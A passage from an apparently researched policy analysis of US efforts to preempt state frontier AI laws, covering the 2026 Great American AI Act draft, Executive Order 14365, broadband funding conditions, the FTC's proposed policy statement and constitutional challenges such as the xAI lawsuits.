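Republican leaders tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to add it to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes one every year. Trump publicly supported the idea. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected again, and the final bill left the language out, so neither chamber voted on preemption. Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December.

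In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The proposal was narrower than the moratorium, but it would still have overridden SB 53 without giving frontier developers similar federal duties.

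### The Great American AI Act

The 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more members from each party joined them in releasing it on June 4. The sponsors wanted comments on this discussion draft before formally introducing a bill.

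The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws, their common law remedies and any rules on what happens after a model is released.

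In exchange, the draft would impose most of SB 53's requirements at the federal level. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers would have to report on new models and disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days. Bullock notes that some of these provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The draft also uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so it could miss the same highly capable models.

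The draft is stronger than the state laws in other respects. Every large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor at least twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a company followed its own framework. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for frameworks. Bullock says xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by describing its safety practices only in general terms. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the federal testing center, far more than its current budget.

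According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the federal definition of a critical safety incident does not require anyone to have suffered harm, so it could cover some near misses that California's SB 53 excludes. But it leaves out SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers.

The draft also has significant weaknesses. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate, because most of the penalties are for things like failing to hire an auditor or denying one access. The whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law, while SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken. Licensed auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had approved caused a catastrophe. An auditor who was too lenient could lose its license, but only if federal officials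 noticed the leniency.

### Which state laws would survive

| State measure | The House's 2025 moratorium | The 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unenforceable for ten years | Mostly displaced for three years, with similar federal duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Unenforceable for ten years | Mostly displaced for three years; the 72-hour deadline would become 15 days |
| A chatbot law for children | Unenforceable for ten years | Survives if it governs how companies offer chatbots; at risk if it requires retraining |
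| A consumer protection suit | Survives | Survives, but orders about training are open to challenge |

The House moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and laws written for chatbots. It would not have blocked suits under general statutes against deceptive practices.

The 2026 draft would clearly displace the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since safety frameworks govern how companies test models and decide whether to release them. The sponsors intend this, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists both among the laws that the act would "federalize". Roll Call observed that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

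The draft's wording does not settle whether some parts of the two laws would survive. California could argue that a duty to report an accident involving a model already on sale concerns what happens after release, and that its whistleblower rules govern employment. A developer would answer that both provisions are part of a statute about frontier development and that Congress meant to replace all of it.

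Chatbot laws are harder to classify because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expects judges to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites a 2012 case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The state said it was regulating sales, but the Supreme Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", which federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring chatbots to remind children to take breaks would be safe from preemption, because a company can add the reminder to a finished product. A rule that a chatbot must never encourage self-harm might not be, if a company could satisfy it only by retraining the model.

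This uncertainty makes the bar wider than its sponsors suggest, since they list only a few laws to be preempted or federalized. Bullock thinks courts would almost certainly also apply it to the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act and to parts of a Texas statute, including a ban on developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He considers Idaho's chatbot law a borderline case. He would accept a bill that displaced only the three frontier laws, and suggests the sponsors amend the text if that is what they mean.

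The draft shields consumer protection suits more than any other state measure. Arizona, for example, could still allege that OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT. Florida's request for an order halting the development of new models would be more vulnerable, even though it rests on general law. The exception for general laws applies only to the section containing the ban, so OpenAI could argue that such an order conflicts with other parts of the act, in which Congress chose audits and disclosure to manage catastrophic risk. Honda won with a similar argument about airbags in *Geier*.

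### Why federal duties change the problem

The House moratorium would have left no American law requiring developers to have a safety plan. Under the draft, the public could still read the companies' frameworks, and states could quote them in deception suits. The hedge depends on whether anyone would enforce the federal duties if the president did not want them enforced.

The sponsors anticipated this problem by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. A state could opt in to receive incident reports and audits, then sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Trahan's office says this means "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". This improves on a federal ceiling that only federal officials can enforce. If it worked, all fifty states could enforce SB 53's main duties, which only California can enforce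 today.

A hostile administration could still obstruct the states. States would opt in under regulations written by the Commerce Department, which could delay issuing them. If the U.S. attorney general sued a developer, states could not sue over the same violations while that case continued, and any state suit already under way would stop. Federal lawyers could then settle for very little. States could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

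The case for accepting such a trade is that the federal government can do work that states cannot. Bullock argues that serious regulation of advanced AI will probably have to be federal, and that Congress should start now because building the expertise takes years. He still concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because of the laws it would prevent states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. State legislatures have acted faster than Congress, and he fears the country would be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026.

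### What happens when the bar expires

The bar on state laws would begin as soon as the act became law, but the federal duties would begin later. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, for instance, the timetable would be:

- **July 1, 2027:** States can no longer enforce laws on model development.
- **Late December 2027:** The federal government must have a system for receiving incident reports.
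- **July 1, 2028:** Large developers must have published their frameworks and hired auditors.
- **July 1, 2030:** The bar, the disclosure duties and the audits all expire.

For up to a year, neither state nor federal law would require a developer to publish or follow a safety framework. The full federal system would operate for only two years of the three-year bar on state laws. Congress could close this gap by starting the bar when the federal duties start.

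When the bar expired, state laws would probably take effect again without a new vote. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law revived once Congress repealed the bankruptcy statute that had displaced it. If the same rule applied, SB 53 would return the day the federal duties lapsed, as a hedge should. But it would be out of date, and some state enforcers might be gone. New York's DIGIT office, for example, depends on developer fees that it could lose for three years.

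Trahan's office says the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. The Cato Institute, which favors free markets, points to the cost of building a large oversight system that would soon lapse. The expiry date also fits poorly with the sponsors' own argument, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the rules must be durable enough to survive changes of administration. An act signed in 2027 would expire about eighteen months into the next president's term.

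The greatest danger at that point is a partial renewal. The bar and the duties are in separate sections, and each expires unless Congress reauthorizes it. Congress could therefore extend the bar and let the duties lapse, leaving a moratorium on state laws about development without the federal duties. A provision ending the bar whenever the duties ended would prevent this unless Congress changed the law again. It would not help if the duties remained law but nobody enforced them.

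### State laws as bargaining leverage

Some supporters of state action think state laws lead industry to accept federal duties, much as DeShazo and Freeman described in climate policy. Only Congress can free companies from state rules, so safety advocates can demand federal rules in exchange.

Obernolte's change of position fits this account. In 2025 he supported a moratorium with no safety duties. In 2026, after California and New York had passed frontier AI laws and Illinois's legislature had approved one, he backed federal duties modeled on them. The state laws gave Congress both a reason to act and a tested text to copy. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on safety frameworks across several states' bills, which makes a federal version easier to defend as moderate.

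Obernolte also needed a Democratic partner, and the one he found was responding to Mythos. Industry has not clearly accepted the bargain. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. State laws probably explain why supporters of preemption are willing to make concessions for it, while the failures of 2025 and the fear caused by Mythos help explain why those concessions grew.

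The leverage also depends on states continuing to pass laws that differ. Complying with three nearly identical statutes takes a developer little more work than complying with one, so companies would gain little from trading them for federal duties that are just as strict. The benefit to companies would be protection from stricter or conflicting laws in the future, and Bullock thinks states should not give that protection away.

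A temporary bar on state AI laws would leave the states with some leverage. If their laws took effect again automatically in 2030, companies would have to go back to Congress for an extension, and safety advocates could ask for stronger duties in exchange. Under a permanent bar, the advocates would have to ask Congress to act.

### The positions of companies, advocates and governors

The leading developers have disagreed about preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium and called for a federal transparency standard instead. Both companies later supported the Illinois bill despite their preference for national rules.

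Most safety groups quoted on the 2026 draft liked some of its duties but disliked its bar on state AI laws more. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

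Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* cites one group's polling in the sponsors' districts, where 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk and 63% of Trahan's felt the same about their local laws. The phrase "efforts to weaken" invites disapproval, so the poll is poor evidence of what voters would think of a deal that also imposed federal duties.

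Free-market and center-right institutes are more sympathetic to a national rule. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as a single federal baseline for frontier development that largely leaves states in charge of how people use AI. Among governors, the Republicans who wrote to Congress in 2025 were defending state authority in general, while Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker have signed frontier laws that the draft would displace.

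### After the midterms

In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on AI rules and that Trump still opposed regulation. Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

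Republicans keep their majorities until January, and the year-end defense bill gives them one more chance to preempt state AI laws. The fight over AI in that bill has centered on chip exports to China, and Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push for stricter controls on those exports.

From January, a bare moratorium is very unlikely to pass. Democrats will decide what comes to a vote, and they have little reason to give up the laws of states that their party governs. They will also struggle to pass a strong federal floor. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

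Each side can therefore block what the other wants most. A deadlock preserves the hedge because state laws stay in force. The obvious compromise is to trade federal duties for some preemption. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argues that the need to survive a veto creates an opening for light-touch regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks a federal standard is possible, but not one that ends the differences among state laws.

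The midterms have thus made the crudest threat to state laws unlikely, but a subtler one remains. A Democratic Congress that wanted to show progress on AI safety might accept a weak national standard that states could not exceed, because Trump would be most likely to sign that kind. But Democrats could also hold out for more. Bullock reports that the House Democrats' AI commission dismissed the Obernolte-Trahan draft because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and Democrats will have more power to insist on changes in 2027 than Trahan had when she negotiated it.

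## What the executive branch can do to state laws without Congress

On December 11, 2025, about a week after Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel state laws, so the order directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them, and argue that existing federal statutes preempt their laws. Most of this work was late or unfinished a year later.

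### What the order says

The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. It also claims that states are making companies build ideological bias into their models. For example, it says the ban on algorithmic discrimination in Colorado's AI Act "may even force AI models to produce false results". The order presents its measures as temporary, until Congress sets a national standard.

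Trump's executive order on state AI laws has exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but they apply only to the bill that White House advisers were to recommend to Congress. They do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law. ZwillGen overstated their reach in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), which told clients that the order explicitly exempts child safety laws from the preemption effort. The White House has said it won't target laws that protect children and consumers, but no state could enforce that promise in court.

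| Tool | Legal authority cited in the order | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | No specific statute | January 10, 2026 | Active since January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Statute on the duties of Commerce's telecommunications agency | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Conditions on broadband grants | Statute that created the grants | March 11, 2026 | Apparently still pending |
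| FCC disclosure standard | No specific statute | Proceeding to start within 90 days of the list | Apparently waiting for the list |
| FTC policy statement | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July, not final |

### The Task Force, the list and the FCC

The Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. This is the order's least controversial tool, because the federal government often sues states and a judge decides who is right. To get a state law struck down, the department has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law, because a conflict with the president's policy is not a legal ground.

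By mid-May the department had sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

The Commerce Department's list would have no legal force of its own, so a state law on it would remain in effect. But states on the list would lose broadband money, and publishing it would start the FCC's 90-day period. The order tells Commerce to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could try to put SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the second group, because both mostly require disclosure.

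Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce had missed its deadline for the list, and there is no sign that it has published one since. Axios thought the deadlines were tight for agencies trying to write novel policies that would survive in court. If Commerce compiled the list honestly, it might also have to include laws from Republican states such as Texas and Utah, which would be awkward for the administration.

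The most direct threat to state frontier AI laws is the order's instruction that the FCC chairman consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid standard could displace much of SB 53. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, not over how companies develop AI. Courts have held that the commission cannot impose net neutrality rules on internet providers, so it would struggle to justify regulating a developer whose software travels over those providers' networks.

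### Conditions on broadband money

The order threatens states' funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The administration changed the program's rules to make construction cheaper, which left about $21 billion over. States had hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on purposes other than building networks. The order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

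The order also directs agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could keep its eligibility by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant. The agreement would act as a temporary moratorium in that state.

The Supreme Court set the main test for such conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, and it sued and lost. The Court held that Congress can use money to influence state policy if it meets these conditions:

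- The spending serves the general welfare.
- The condition is clear enough for states to know what they are accepting.
- The condition relates to the federal interest in the program, which in that case was safe highways.
- The condition does not require states to do something unconstitutional.
- The financial pressure does not amount to compulsion.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found for the first time that Congress had put too much financial pressure on states. Under the 2010 health care law, states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, could lose all their federal Medicaid money. That was more than 10% of an average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The Court let the federal government withhold the new money from states that refused, but not the money they already received.

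States would probably lose an argument that the broadband condition is coercive, because the $21 billion is a one-time sum and less than 1% of what all the states together spend in a year. Their better argument is that the condition is unrelated to the program, since a developer's safety plan has little to do with rural internet access. The order addresses this objection by requiring Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. *Dole* did not settle how close the connection must be.

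The strongest objection is that Congress did not write this condition. *Dole* and *NFIB* both concerned terms that Congress had put in a statute, while the 2021 broadband law does not mention state AI rules. Commerce would have to show that its general power to run the program lets it add the condition itself. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar attempt by Trump's first administration to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized it.

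*NFIB* also repeated an older rule that the federal government may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted its money. A state whose signed grant agreement doesn't mention AI could therefore resist an AI condition added later. Its claim to the leftover money is weaker, because Commerce has not yet approved how states may spend it. States would answer that Congress meant them to have it. In December 2025, 164 state legislators told Commerce that non-deployment investments were "not optional extras", according to Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*.

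California has had a similar dispute over telecommunications law. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state accepted $1.4 billion in November 2026 to build networks, although consumer advocates feared that the terms would in effect nullify its net neutrality law. The state's utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). If the dispute reaches court, the vagueness claim would matter because *Dole* requires clear terms. But a state that accepts money under terms it disputes also risks a judge adopting the federal government's interpretation.

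The main documented effect of the threat to broadband funding is delay, which has affected states with and without AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs the program, postponed its March guidance on the money and on which states might be ineligible for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

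In September, NTIA released a plan to spend some of the $21 billion on connecting more homes and businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that guidance on other uses would follow once the agency had a better idea of the cost. The steps in the plan could take 277 days, until June 2027. One expert estimated that the new connections would cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion to withhold from states, so the threat is shrinking. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September.

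### When an agency can displace state law

A federal agency can preempt state law if Congress has given it power over the subject and it uses that power to make a binding rule. The Comptroller of the Currency met both requirements when it exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in 2004. The FCC lacked the necessary power from Congress when it tried to ban state net neutrality rules.

An agency's opinion that a state law conflicts with federal law does not by itself override the state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug had sued the manufacturer over its warning label and won. The Food and Drug Administration had written in the introduction to a regulation that federal approval of a label preempted such suits. The Supreme Court gave this statement no weight, partly because the agency had not given states a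 chance to comment on it, and upheld the musician's award.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which opposes state laws that the commission says impose ideology on AI. The comment period closed on July 31. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

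The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue accuracy and the goals they give it, so a company that secretly steers the system toward another goal may be deceiving them. Under the FTC's proposed statement, this holds even when the company is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. In its announcement (2026), the commission concludes that federal law implicitly displaces such a state law wherever the two conflict.

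This argument has a gap, because the proposal also says a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. If so, the company could obey both governments by following the state law and disclosing that it does. The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, which is difficult because state consumer protection laws have worked alongside the FTC Act for decades.

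The proposal is also weak because it is a policy statement, which is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP (2026) points out. The FTC took the unusual step of inviting comments on it, which addresses one of the problems in *Wyeth* but does not turn a statement of opinion into a rule. The FTC can make binding rules on deceptive practices, but Congress requires it to follow a slow procedure.

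The FTC's main example, a Colorado law, was also out of date. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed the law before the FTC published its proposal, though the FTC did acknowledge in the proposal that the state had revised its act. In any case, the FTC's theory would do little against a frontier AI law such as SB 53, which sets no requirements for what developers' models should say.

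The FTC's proposal could influence companies even without preempting state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the FTC is threatening to sue companies for obeying state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that filed comments with two other organizations, says the proposal is so vague that officials could use it to pressure developers informally. EFF also argues that the First Amendment does not let the FTC decide which AI answers are accurate enough.

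### The dispute over presidential power

Days after Trump signed the order, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In its comments, EPIC adds that lawmaking belongs to Congress, which has already declined to stop states from regulating AI, and that neither an executive order nor a policy statement can get around that decision.

The administration's best defense is that the order claims less power than critics suggest. It directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and sends disputes about state laws to the courts. Supporters also think states overstate their need to act. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress told Commerce that general laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks and warned that burdensome state rules could help China take the lead.

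On the law, the critics are right about presidents and mostly right about the agencies in this case. Agencies can sometimes displace state law, as the Comptroller did, but neither the FTC nor the FCC has clear authority over state AI laws. Older statutes might give agencies that power even though Congress refused to pass a moratorium, but it is hard to believe that Congress granted it decades ago without anyone noticing.

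Most of the order's effects would also be easy to reverse. The next president could revoke the order, close the Task Force and drop the grant conditions. A court ruling that a state law is unconstitutional would be much harder to undo.

Congress could also make the agencies' theories irrelevant. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bar new state duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. If Congress passed that version, an agency could hardly argue that strict state laws frustrate federal policy.

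### Whether states legislated less after the order

States kept introducing AI bills after the order. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), an Associated Press review published by ABC News in June 2026, cited the Future of Privacy Forum's finding that states had already introduced more bills than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. The review reported no sign that the administration had withheld money from a state over AI. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's frontier AI bill, dismissed the threat, saying that Illinois is "pretty independent."

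Later counts agree. EPIC reported over 1,200 bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in 2026 as of July. In December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported an industry association's finding that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had introduced AI legislation. The association opposes inconsistent state rules, so it has some reason to emphasize their number, but its finding is consistent with the other counts.

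These totals are a poor measure of safety because they count a major bill and a minor one equally. EPIC's examples include a task force in Alaska and a resolution recognizing part of Florida as a region for AI innovation. EPIC also says that more than 80% of the bills introduced did not become law. If the order led one legislator to abandon a bill like SB 53 while ten others proposed lessons on AI in schools, the total would rise but the hedge would be weaker.

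A count of bills also misses those that legislators never introduced and the provisions they cut from drafts to avoid a fight with the White House. The Associated Press found that legislators had moved from broad bills to more targeted ones, but it attributed the shift to earlier resistance from governors who found the broad bills too onerous. Federal pressure may also have contributed. Interest in AI grew in 2026 for other reasons too, including the release of Mythos, so legislators might have introduced even more bills without the order.

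The industry association names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the states most active on AI safeguards. All four are wealthy and have Democratic legislatures, so they are unlikely to give way over broadband money. If the order deterred anyone, it was probably legislators in poorer or Republican-led states. Researchers could look for that effect by comparing the bills that legislators there asked staff to draft with the bills they introduced.

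## Constitutional challenges to state AI laws

A court can strike down a state AI law that violates the Constitution even if Congress and federal agencies do nothing. Companies can bring these cases themselves, so state laws are at risk under any president. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. But Elon Musk's xAI has challenged other AI laws in three states, and some of its arguments would also apply to laws on frontier models.

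| Case | Federal district court and filing date | State law | Main claims | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* | Central California, December 29, 2025 | AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Free speech, trade secrets, vagueness | Judge refused an injunction; Ninth Circuit appeal pending |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado, April 9, 2026 | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness, equal protection | Colorado replaced the law in May before any ruling on these claims |
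| *X.AI v. Ellison* | Minnesota, July 27, 2026 | Ban on AI "nudification" tools | Free speech | Judge refused an injunction on September 4; xAI appealed |

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Because it protects Congress's power, Congress can waive it by clearly authorizing states to act.

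A state law that favors local businesses over outside ones almost always fails in court. In 1978, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on most waste from other states. SB 53 should easily survive a challenge on this ground, because it treats all developers alike and most of the leading ones are Californian.

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The grower would have needed a new packing plant costing about $200,000, and the Court found the state's interest in its reputation for good fruit too slight to justify the expense.

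In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court considered a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in cramped pens. Farms in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

The producers lost more narrowly on the *Pike* test, by 5–4. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she believed judges could not weigh money against moral concern for animals. An AI company that proved a heavier burden might therefore do better. However, California's interest in preventing mass deaths is easier to defend than its interest in the welfare of pigs.

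A developer's best evidence of a heavier burden would be that training a separate frontier model for each state is impractical. xAI also objected that Colorado's law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* adds that xAI said the law applied wherever the interaction took place. The pork decision leaves some room for this argument because the Court distinguished California's ban from an earlier Illinois law that had directly regulated deals between people with no connection to Illinois.

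These arguments are weak against SB 53. A developer can obey it and still sell the same model in every state, and the paperwork costs little compared with the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* notes that the trial court dismissed Commerce Clause claims against California's climate disclosure laws, which also applied to companies based elsewhere. The "speed limits" on AI development that California's attorney general proposed in December would be much more vulnerable, since they could delay a model for customers everywhere.

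### When required disclosure becomes compelled speech

Free speech is a more serious threat to SB 53, because the law relies so heavily on disclosure. The First Amendment restricts laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts use three main tests, and the choice of test often decides the case:

- Under the most lenient, a state can require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own products or services if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.
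- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to most other commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going much further than necessary.
- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and must show that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws survive this.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so.

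The Court limited the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including clinics that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply the test because the notice was about the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is controversial.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that supporters had presented as a transparency measure. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reports would make companies express opinions on divisive subjects. It suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated such content without making them define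 it.

### The climate disclosure ruling

The Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* is the best guide to how it might treat SB 53. The case concerned two California laws, SB 253 on greenhouse gas emissions and SB 261 on the financial risks that climate change poses to companies. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the result a partial victory for the business groups that had sued.

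The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated these reports as commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. The court compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". It also credited studies finding that this kind of mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

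The court reached the opposite result for emissions by suppliers and customers, which it thought too remote from a company's own business. It also found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, SB 261 required companies to predict uncertain events and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court thought California could use less restrictive methods, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

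The divided decision concerned only whether to block the laws before trial. The court also told the trial judge to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions. If it cannot, California could lose even the reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed.

### xAI's challenge to training-data disclosure

The next decision could come in *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI argues that the law compels speech and the disclosure of trade secrets, while the attorney general told the Ninth Circuit that the information helps consumers compare products and is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

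The trial judge refused to block the law and applied intermediate scrutiny, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports. xAI called that decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its appeal (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). On November 18 the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse it, and ten days later the court had not yet ruled, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

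Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But some supporters of the California law that xAI is challenging expect the state to win. The climate decision somewhat supports their view, because what a company used to train a model is a fact about its own operations. A narrow ruling for California would not settle whether SB 53 would survive a challenge, since listing datasets involves far less prediction than describing how a company will handle a catastrophic risk.

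### Equal protection and the Colorado case

The Justice Department's case against Colorado depended on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that treat people differently by race and a somewhat less strict test to laws that treat them differently by sex. Most other distinctions need only a rational basis.

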